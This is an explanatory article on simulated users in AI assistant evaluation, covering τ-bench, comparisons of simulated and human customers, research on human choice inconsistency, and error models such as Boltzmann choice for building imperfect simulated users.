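# Making Simulated Users Imperfect: Inconsistency, Noise and Bounded Rationality in Model-Played Users

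## What simulated users are and how they differ from people by default

A simulated user is a language model, or a program built around one, that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers test assistants with simulated users because a fixed list of questions cannot react to the assistant's replies, and hiring people for every test run is slow and expensive. A model given a one-paragraph description of a customer can hold the same conversation with each new version of the assistant.

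Simulated users are useful only if the model behaves enough like a person. Researchers have found that simulated users are more polite, more forthcoming and easier to satisfy than people. Designers have responded by adding imperfections, so that a simulated user makes wrong choices, changes its mind, has limited memory and doesn't fully know what it wants. But human mistakes have a pattern, so a simulated user can make mistakes as often as people do but in different situations.

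### One task from τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) contains 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The assistant under test has a written company policy and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer. Its system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts, contains an instruction hidden from the assistant.

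One of these instructions tells the model to play Mei Davis, who lives in ZIP code 80217. Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should make both requests together. If the shop can grant only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad today, and very brief. The prompt supplies a goal, some private facts, a rule for choosing between the two requests, and a hint of her manner.

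The simulated customer opens the conversation. The assistant then answers or uses a tool, for instance to look up the order, and the customer sees the answers but not the tool use. At each of the customer's turns, the program gives the model playing the customer the hidden instruction and the messages so far, and the model writes the next message. The conversation ends when that model writes an agreed stop marker. In the Davis task, the policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the assistant has to refuse to do both, quote a saving of $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and carry out the return once Davis chooses it. A script then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the assistant's messages for the two amounts. The assistant scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

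This scheme doesn't allow for a customer who makes mistakes. If Davis picked the exchange, the database would end up in the wrong state and the assistant would fail a task it had handled properly. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each instruction until it led to a single outcome, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to catch remaining ambiguities. The model's random word choice still varies the customer's phrasing between runs, which helps test whether an assistant succeeds reliably, but what the customer wants doesn't change. Newer benchmarks follow the same approach. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) instructs the model playing the customer to follow its scenario strictly, invent nothing, and hold back information until the assistant asks for it.

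### Preferences and errors

A preference is a ranking of outcomes. Davis, for example, prefers a larger saving to a smaller one. Economists express such a ranking as utility, a number for each outcome that is higher the more the person wants it. Davis's utility can be the money she saves, which is $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. A perfectly rational Davis always chooses the return. If she chooses the exchange, she makes an error by her own standard and saves $12.40 less.

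People make errors like this constantly. In an influential explanation from the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people have limited information, time and capacity to calculate, so they often settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He called this bounded rationality. On this account, errors should cluster in choices that require more memory or arithmetic than the person can manage.

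Suppose Davis faces the same choice on many days. If she picks the exchange occasionally and without a pattern, her errors are random, and an assistant can learn her preference by asking several times and taking the majority answer. She might instead pick the exchange every time because two cheaper items sound like a bigger saving than one returned bottle. That error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction on the same kind of choice, so asking again only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Two simulated users can therefore have the same 20% error rate but pose very different problems for an assistant.

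The difference matters a great deal in experiments on deference, where an assistant can either act on its own estimate of what the user wants or let the user decide. If the user never errs, deferring is never the worse option, which is also the result in the off-switch game, the formal model of this situation. An assistant that always defers therefore gets a perfect score, so testing whether it knows when to defer requires a user who can make mistakes.

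### The same tasks with people in the user's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares default simulated users with people on the 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through the crowd-work site Prolific to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered the full set of tasks, which gave 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same assistant.

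To compare them they defined the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores that runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right)$$

The four D scores cover behaviour: communication style, the way information comes out, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each one averages several simple counts, such as the share of the user's messages that contain a polite word. If a count comes to $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

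$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48 out of 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the assistant's success with the simulator and its success with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, calculate the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the assistant match those that people gave in a survey after each conversation.

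Groups of people score 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, not 100, because one group differs from the next. The best of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. That is no longer the record, since researchers have now run purpose-trained simulators on the same index, as in *OdysSim* (2026). Stronger models were not reliably better simulated users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the small, older GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

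Communication style accounts for about 7 of the nearly 17 points separating DeepSeek-V3.1 from people on this index, and survey ratings account for almost 4. So most of the gap comes from tone and generosity in grading, which have little to do with bad decisions. The index also counts behaviours across whole sets of conversations, regardless of where they occur. People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of their messages, and a simulator that hedged in a random 7.3% of its own would get full marks on that count. A simulator can therefore score well on the index while making errors that are nothing like human errors.

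The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and it is the study's most practical finding, because a developer who tests only on simulated users will overestimate the assistant. But a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is more realistic, since anyone could bring 77.8% down to 63.6% by making a simulated customer garble its order numbers at random. Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or human conversation, and the assistant did worse with all four than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions.

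The success figures also reflect τ-bench's strict scoring. In 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, the person playing the customer thought the task had succeeded.

### Four differences in behaviour

Simulated users write in a single register, which is more polite than people's. They also write fewer very short messages. 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Studies in other settings also find that simulated users write longer messages. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, a model playing a searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8.

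Simulated users also give too much information too early. In one pair of conversations, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, later confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. An assistant that only talks to customers like the simulated one never has to work out what information is missing.

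Some simulators express uncertainty more often than people do, although Zhou and colleagues write that simulators lack genuine uncertainty. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, hedged in 3.0% and used phrases of certainty about ten times as often as people did. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports an even larger excess of uncertainty for a default simulator, with a rate of 0.24 against 0.05 for people. The problem is that simulators express doubt that isn't tied to anything the user doesn't know. The person returning the air purifier said "I am not sure" when asked to identify an order, where the missing knowledge mattered. GPT-4o, exchanging a set of luggage under a clear instruction, wrote about being cursed with bad luck and crossing its fingers. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a pattern,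 so they cannot show how common it is.

Simulated users also push back less than people do. When the assistant pulled up the wrong airline reservation in one conversation, the person answered with a flat no and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and moved on to adding bags to another one. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and simulators in general used less accusatory language. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise found real users blunter and more emotional than simulated ones, particularly about failed deliveries and poor service. The evidence is weaker than for politeness, since Zhou and colleagues counted such phrases over all messages without checking that the assistant had just made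 a mistake. Even so, this difference may matter most for an experiment on deference, because giving the user the final say protects nobody if the user goes along with whatever the assistant has done.

Changing the prompt did not remove these differences in two studies. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Politeness moved towards the human level, but expressions of uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate (7% against 6%), rose to 13%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* also tested several prompts, including one with examples of real users' terse messages, and a classifier could still easily separate simulated sessions from real ones.

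One contrary result comes from programming. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to say which was real. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing and found a large gap between simulated and real users. These results can both be true, because each conversation may pass for human while the whole collection covers too little of the range of real users, which judges who see one pair at a time would not notice.

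### Which model plays the user, and which people it stands for

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on the τ-bench shop tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nine points is large enough to be mistaken for a real improvement in the assistant.

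The human part of the study used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks where the assistant had failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer to tasks where it had always succeeded. Average success over the 18 tasks was 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants, but these averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was 39.0%. The average gap per level was 15.1 points.

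Some of that two-way error may come from the study's design. Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by their simulated results, using only five runs per task. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time and land in the hardest group. It will then look easier when measured again, even with the same simulated customer. When the researchers reran the simulation with a prompt asking for less politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They read this as sensitivity to the prompt, but chance would also move tasks between levels. Chance could also contribute to the overestimate on easier tasks, so the size of both errors is less certain than it appears.

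Their analysis of failed conversations gives more direct evidence about user error. They examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. With people, the user alone was at fault in 62.2% of cases and the assistant alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Simulated users therefore make many mistakes, but a developer who studied only simulated failures would focus on fixing the assistant's execution and learn too little about handling customers who misunderstand or do half of what the task requires.

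Only some of the style differences appeared again. Simulated customers wrote messages about as long as people's, so long-windedness seems to depend on the model and the prompt. They still used polite phrases more often, in 39.2% of messages compared with 19.9% for people.

Human results also vary between groups, so there is no single human figure for simulated users to match. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human results averaged 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

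### People acting from a script

The people in both studies were playing a part. A Prolific participant assigned the role of Mei Davis doesn't really have the water bottle or the debts described in the scenario, so they may give up sooner than a real customer or care less about the result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need.

Parts of the procedure also removed human error from the human data. Participants in the Zhou study could see the instruction in a panel beside the chat, so they had little need to remember it. A language model then graded each conversation on whether the participant had followed the instruction and avoided inventing facts, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, six of which a researcher had found acceptable. A participant who mixed up two orders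 or left out half of the request could be excluded as careless, though real customers do both. The true gap between default simulators and people could well be larger than the measured gap between 76.0 and 92.7.

The script also limits what counts as an error. Because the instruction tells participants what they prefer, they can misread or ignore it, but they cannot be mistaken about what they want or change their minds by the end. Newer work such as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulators with 351 sessions of real users, who are not acting from a script. But a log of a real session usually records only what the user chose, not whether they would have preferred another option, so there is usually no standard for judging whether the choice was an error.

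## Describing the target: how real people are inconsistent

The simplest way to detect errors in people's choices is to give the same person the same choice twice. If their preference is fixed and their two answers differ, one must be an error. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with survey questions and small gambles for money.

Retest agreement is the share of repeated questions that people answer the same way. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) measured retest agreement of 80.7% and 76.0% in two experiments with gambles. Surveys give similar figures. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) typically had people choose between two candidates or policies, asked them a few other questions, and then repeated the original one word for word.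 Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, so agreement was 77%, compared with the 50% that flipping a coin each time would give.

A simulated user that changes its answer to a random quarter of repeated questions would match these numbers but still be a poor copy of a person. Retest agreement doesn't show which questions people get wrong, and it misses systematic errors, such as Mei Davis picking the exchange every time. Human inconsistency has at least six properties that retest agreement leaves out, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

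### Property 1: errors are commonest between close options

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee offered gambles to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. A card showed a hand of poker dice and a prize. The participant could refuse the gamble or roll five dice. A roll that beat the hand won the prize, and any other roll lost five cents. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize and made each offer many times.

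The economic theory Mosteller and Nogee were testing implies that a person refuses a gamble whenever its prize is below some amount and accepts it whenever the prize is above that amount. They instead expected answers to fluctuate, as they do when people judge which of two similar lights is brighter. They defined a person as indifferent at the prize he or she accepted half the time, and concluded that preference normally comes in degrees. Someone may quite reliably refuse a gamble with a small prize and accept one with a large prize, but waver over the prizes in between.

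Later experiments used many more questions. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave the same people 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions, and used the answers to compare theories of how people value risk. Spicer and colleagues tested the effect of closeness directly. In their first experiment, 155 people chose between the gambles in each of 50 pairs four times, with one choice per person counting for real money. People repeated their choices more often when the two gambles were further apart in expected value, the probability-weighted average payout.

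Their second experiment, with 28 people and 12 repetitions, was less conclusive, since one statistical method detected a small effect of expected value and another favoured no effect. This may be because expected value is the wrong measure of how close two gambles are. A cautious person may find two gambles equally attractive even though one pays more on average, and will waver between them. Closeness has to be measured by the value the person places on each gamble. An experimenter must estimate those values, but the designer of a simulated user can set them.

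In three of the first experiment's 50 pairs, one gamble was plainly better. Of the 166 participants, 155 chose the better gamble at least ten times out of twelve. Spicer and colleagues excluded the other 11 as inattentive, so their agreement figures describe a slightly more careful group than the one they recruited. Still, most people rarely get an obvious choice wrong. Davis should therefore seldom confuse savings of $54.04 and $41.64, but might often confuse savings of $42.00 and $41.64. A simulated user with uniform error, meaning the same chance of a mistake on every choice, would confuse both pairs equally often.

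In 2009 Xavier Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate the same films on three occasions. Ratings at the ends of the scale were more stable than ratings in the middle, so an assistant that learns from ratings gets its least reliable information on films the user felt lukewarm about.

### Property 2: many errors have a direction

People's errors can go one way more often than the other, which wavering alone would not explain. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found this pattern in an experiment reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with similar expected values. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked a bet from each pair.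 About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

Someone with a single ranking of two bets should put the higher price on the one they picked. When students had picked the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, but when they had picked the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

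Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random errors could explain this. They supposed that each student had one true preference per pair, with one error rate for reporting it when choosing and another when pricing. In the version of this model that best fits the data, the two kinds of reversal must be equally common, whatever the error rates are. In the actual data, students picked the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

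They explain the direction by how people work out a price. The prize is already in dollars, so people start from it and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not by enough, so they overprice long shots. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

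The second experiment also asked what people would pay to buy each bet, instead of what they would accept to sell it, and reversals in the predicted direction became less common but didn't disappear. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final decision. Eleven still made at least one such reversal.

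An assistant could see the same effect if it asked a customer which of two insurance plans they prefer and then what each plan is worth to them. The two answers may give opposite rankings, and asking again wouldn't show which ranking to trust.

Errors can also depend on which options are being compared. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the first and last. A person who does this has intransitive preferences, because they prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first.

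Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten possible comparisons 20 times. For six of the eight, the majority choices ran in a circle, always in the direction he had predicted. Because he selected the people and designed the gambles to produce circles, the result shows that such errors are possible but doesn't show that they are common. When he tried three sets of gambles on 36 new students, 13 met his criterion for circular choice with the original set, but only six did when the chances were further apart.

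### Property 3: people differ from one another, and the differences last

A group average can describe almost nobody in the group. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, 127 always reversed their preference after picking a safe bet, but some never did. Two of Tversky's eight selected participants had no circular preferences. In Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, the Harvard students tended to avoid risk and the Guardsmen tended to seek it. One student behaved so erratically that the researchers couldn't estimate his preferences.

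Differences like these matter for a simulator only if they last, and Mosteller and Nogee found some evidence that they do. They used simple gambles to work out how much each person valued different amounts of money, then predicted whether that person would accept more complicated gambles. The predictions were right in general direction but less accurate than the researchers had hoped, so each person's preferences carried over to some extent between tasks.

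The amount of noise also differs between people. John Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001) describes an experiment in which people made the same set of risky choices five times. The noise faded with repetition for some of them but not others.

All of this evidence comes from people choosing between gambles over a few months at most, so it doesn't establish that someone who is erratic with gambles will also be erratic when booking a flight. Still, it makes giving every simulated user the same error rate hard to defend. Suppose half the users in a test err on 5% of choices and the other half on 35%. The average is 20%, the same as if every user erred at that rate, but an assistant that can tell the two groups apart should defer much more readily to the group that errs less.

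### Property 4: errors cluster in time

In both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, people's two answers to the same question agreed less often when more choices came between them. This wouldn't happen if every error were independent. In the second experiment, which ran over three days, a night's sleep made no additional difference. The most likely explanation is that people drift gradually, so two answers given close together come from a similar state of mind.

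People's agreement also rose as the experiments went on, although they received no feedback. But in the first experiment, 87.7% of participants moved away from the gambles with the higher expected value over time. People increasingly followed a simple rule of picking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, found however that people can learn to choose more as utility theory predicts. They showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, also without feedback.

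Tiredness may not simply make users' mistakes more random, though designers often picture it that way. Spicer and colleagues' participants made 200 or 300 choices in a session, and their agreement rose, whereas it should have fallen if tiredness mainly added randomness. They may not have been tired, or tiredness may have pushed them towards a simple rule, which would make them more consistent but no more accurate. A simulated user that only gets noisier towards the end of a long conversation would miss that second possibility.

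The evidence on mood and attention is mostly correlational. In an appendix, Jenke and King report that preoccupied people give less stable answers to ordinary survey questions. They tried to experimentally change how much people's minds wandered, but failed. So preoccupation may cause unstable answers, or the same people may be prone to both.

### Property 5: people sometimes vary on purpose

People can vary their choices deliberately rather than by mistake, as when someone orders a different lunch every day. In 2017 the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested whether people also do this when the question stays the same. They asked participants the same question several times in a row and told them it would be repeated. Many participants still gave different answers, mainly when neither option was clearly better. Some were willing to pay for a coin flip to decide. Forgetting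 can't explain these results, because participants knew they had just answered the question.

PPC Land, a trade news site, describes a similar experiment by Jenke and King. They told respondents that Candidate A had a 75% chance of being better for them and for the country, and then asked them to choose between Candidates A and B in four separate elections. The best strategy is to choose A all four times, but 45% of respondents didn't. The average over eight versions of the experiment was 50.5%. People may be matching their votes to the odds by choosing A three times and B once.

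But carelessness could produce almost the same figure. If people pick the wrong option 13% of the time, independently on each occasion, two answers to the same question will differ about 23% of the time, as they did in Jenke and King's surveys, and about 43% of people will make at least one mistake in four choices. However, respondents in the candidate experiment already had the answer in front of them, so by property 1 they should have made fewer mistakes than in an ordinary survey. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment is better evidence that people are inconsistent on purpose, because its participants knew the questions were repeated and some paid to randomise.

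Deliberate changes by a simulated user need to be recorded differently from slips. Otherwise an assistant that overrules a user who wants variety will score well for correcting a mistake.

### Property 6: people have limited access to their own reasons and preferences

In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their own behaviour, and instead give a plausible explanation, much as an outside observer would. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs on some trials, and asked participants to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Most swaps went unnoticed, and participants readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall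 called this choice blindness.

The interviews in the older gambling studies give a more mixed picture, because participants could know their own method and still be wrong about the preferences it produced. One of Tversky's participants said that he picked the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Tversky confirmed that this described the participant's choices well. But when asked whether choosing this way could lead to circular preferences, the participant said he didn't think so, though he wasn't sure. After Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

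Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had less insight. One defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. The experimenter replied that his chance of winning was far below a half, and the student admitted that he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

People may also fail to notice their inconsistency. Jenke and King cite earlier surveys in which 9,472 people each answered one question twice within a few minutes, and none mentioned the repetition. Some may have noticed and kept quiet. But if most did not notice, an assistant can't count on users to catch their own contradictions, and a user who confidently confirms a choice may be unaware of having said the opposite earlier. A simulated user whose prompt lists all its preferences has the opposite problem, because it can always check them.

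### When noise around one ranking is not enough

Property 1 alone would be fairly easy to build. The designer gives every option a value and adds some randomness, so the simulated user mostly picks the more valuable option and errs most often when two values are close. Tversky's data can be used to test whether this is enough.

In three of his gambles, *a* pays $5.00 with a chance of 7/24, *c* pays $4.50 with a chance of 9/24, and *e* pays $4.00 with a chance of 11/24. One participant chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time and *c* over *e* 60% of the time. If the participant has a single value for each gamble, *a* is worth more to them than *c*, and *c* more than *e*. The gap in value is widest between *a* and *e*, so slips should be rarest there, and the participant should choose *a* over *e* at least 70% of the time.

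This requirement is strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, who use it to test language models, write it in a form equivalent to this, where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$:

$$P(x,z) \ge \max\big(P(x,y),\,P(y,z)\big) \quad \text{whenever } P(x,y) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(y,z) \ge \tfrac12$$

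Tversky's participant chose *a* over *e* in only three of 20 trials (15%). No single set of values can produce that pattern if the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option. A fixed slip rate can't produce it either, because it would give the same percentage for all three pairs. A violation this large means something besides noise is changing the participant's choices.

A participant's choices can look circular over many trials even if their preferences were never circular. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who meets a student every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Two times in three, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her preferences look circular, but she always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught,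 and she teaches in a different building each day. On any given day, she ranks the three places in an ordinary order from nearest to farthest.

A mixture of rankings like hers still has limits. For any three options it must satisfy

$$P(x,y) + P(y,z) - P(x,z) \le 1$$

The professor's choices come to exactly 1. Those of Tversky's participant come to 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But each percentage rests on only 20 choices, so chance could easily produce an excess of 0.15. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as chance alone would produce them. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) also calls Tversky's conclusion controversial. The circles in his data are therefore good evidence that one fixed ranking with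 noise is too simple, but only weakly suggest that anyone holds circular preferences.

### Stable preferences or preferences made on the spot

Researchers disagree about what causes this inconsistency. Some think people have stable preferences but report them with noise, while others think people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked.

Jenke and King defend a version of the stable view. They argue that decades of surveys have found systematic, repeatable patterns in people's opinions, and that even determined attempts to change those opinions usually fail. They are replying to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many survey respondents have no real opinion on major issues and answer more or less at random. They also tested the other traditional explanation for why people switch answers, which is bad questions. They compared four questions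 from a national election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed how often people switched. They conclude that much of the switching comes from randomness in people themselves, even when people know what they prefer and the question is clear.

They add that a study of voters in 1948 found about as much switching as their own surveys did. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 1948 figure could be anywhere between 11% and 33%.

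The best evidence for constructed preferences is the kind of reversal Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Nearly all the reversals went one way, which randomness doesn't explain. Several stable rankings could explain it only if the type of question determined which ranking was active, which is most of what the constructed view claims. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned that inferring a person's values from choices may give different results from inferring them from prices.

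Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, summarise a recent theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues of how people could construct their preferences. In this theory, people first compare their situation with past ones to decide what sort it is, and this determines how much weight they put on price and quality. Suppose a fancy jam costs $3 more than a plain one and is four points better on a quality scale. In a farm shop, where jam feels like a treat, a shopper might value each point at $1, so the fancy jam is worth the extra money. In a convenience store, the same shopper might value each point at 50 cents and buy the plain jam, without having made a mistake in either shop.

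One way to separate the two views is to show people their inconsistency and see how they respond. If they have a stable preference, they should recognise one of their answers as a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 students who had reversed their preferences for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter showed how he could exploit them. He could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at their own low price, and start again. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt.

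Nine out of 11 may overstate the support for stable preferences, because the experimenter grew more insistent as the interviews went on, and some of the nine may have constructed a new preference to satisfy him. The two who refused are harder to explain if preferences are stable.

On the stable view, a simulator stores one ranking, adds errors to the user's answers, and counts any departure from the ranking as a mistake. An assistant can then learn the ranking by asking often enough. If a user has several rankings, as the professor does, the simulator also needs a rule for when each one is active. Averaging the answers would then mislead the assistant, which should instead find out which ranking is active that day.

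On the constructed view, the program has to work out each answer from the wording of the question, the other options and the setting, so the assistant's own questions help to create the preference it is trying to discover. There may also be no ranking to judge an answer against, which is a problem for an experiment on deference, where the researcher needs to know whether the assistant was right to overrule the user. The practical solution is to store a ranking anyway and treat the effects of wording and context as systematic errors around it. The experiment can then be scored, but the researcher has assumed that the stored ranking is what the user really wants.

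## Choosing a rule for decision errors and setting its rate

A simulated user with a stored ranking still needs a rule for departing from it. Writing in the prompt that the user makes a mistake one time in five gives the designer little control, because the language model then determines which choices go wrong, and nobody has a record of which ones were mistakes. The model also can't maintain that rate across many conversations, because it has access only to the current one.

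### Separating the choice from the words

In a more reliable design, a program computes the user's choice from the stored utilities, an error rule sometimes changes it, and the language model only puts the result into words.

For Mei Davis, the program would store 54.04 for the return and 41.64 for the exchange. When the assistant offers her both, the program calculates each choice's probability under the error rule and draws one at random. If it draws the exchange, the language model receives the conversation so far, a description of Davis's manner, and an instruction to ask for the exchange, and writes something like "just do the exchange". The program records that she preferred the return, chose the exchange and lost $12.40.

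The language model shouldn't see the utilities. If its prompt mentions that Davis wants the larger saving, the model may make her hesitate, or may correct a mistake that the program made on purpose. The program should also check that the model's message contains the choice the program drew.

The designer has to decide what happens when the assistant asks Davis whether she is sure. If the program draws again, most errors disappear, and an assistant can catch them by asking everything twice. If the program keeps the first draw, Davis confirms her mistake every time. People fall somewhere in between, because their answers agree more often when little has happened between them.

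*UXSim* (2026), a simulator of people using search engines, partly follows this design. A separate component picks the user's next action. One version of that component learns from records of real users, using features such as the number of queries so far and the time spent. In the most advanced version, however, a language model picks the action, so a designer can't simply set an error rate.

### The B-Pref rules

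The usual starting point is a set of error rules from robot learning. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated a teacher who compares two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A learning algorithm uses the answers to infer what the teacher wants the robot to do. Each moment of a clip has a hidden score, and the clip's utility is the sum of these scores. Researchers still test robot learners on scripted teachers that answer from a hidden score, as in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025).

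The simplest rule is uniform error. The program finds the better option and switches to the other one with a fixed probability ε, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1.

Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of choosing an option $i$ with utility $U_i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta U_j}}$$

where the sum covers every option on offer, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the best one. With two options whose utilities differ by a gap $g$, the probability of an error is

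$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta g}}$$

At β = 0 the user picks at random, and its error rate falls to zero as β goes to infinity. For any β in between, errors are most common when the gap is small, as they are for people. The error probability never exceeds one half, even on the closest choice.

β means nothing without the units of utility. If Davis's utility is in dollars and β is 1, she picks the exchange over the return about once in 240,000 choices. If her utility is in hundreds of dollars and β is still 1, she picks it 47% of the time. A designer who copies a value of β from another study without copying its scale could get either.

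Short-sighted weighting changes the utilities themselves. If a clip has $H$ moments and $r_t$ is the score at moment $t$, the teacher judges it by

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

where γ (gamma) is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, the value in Lee and colleagues' tests, a moment ten steps before the end has about 35% of the weight of the last one. Suppose clip A scores 1 on each of its first ten moments and nothing on the last ten, while clip B scores nothing on the first ten and 0.8 on each of the last ten. A is better by 10 points to 8, but the short-sighted teacher values A at 2.3 and B at 5.2. Since this teacher has no randomness, it picks B every time. This is the only rule of the set that produces a systematic error. A simulated customer could use the same formula to give too much weight to whatever the assistant mentioned last.

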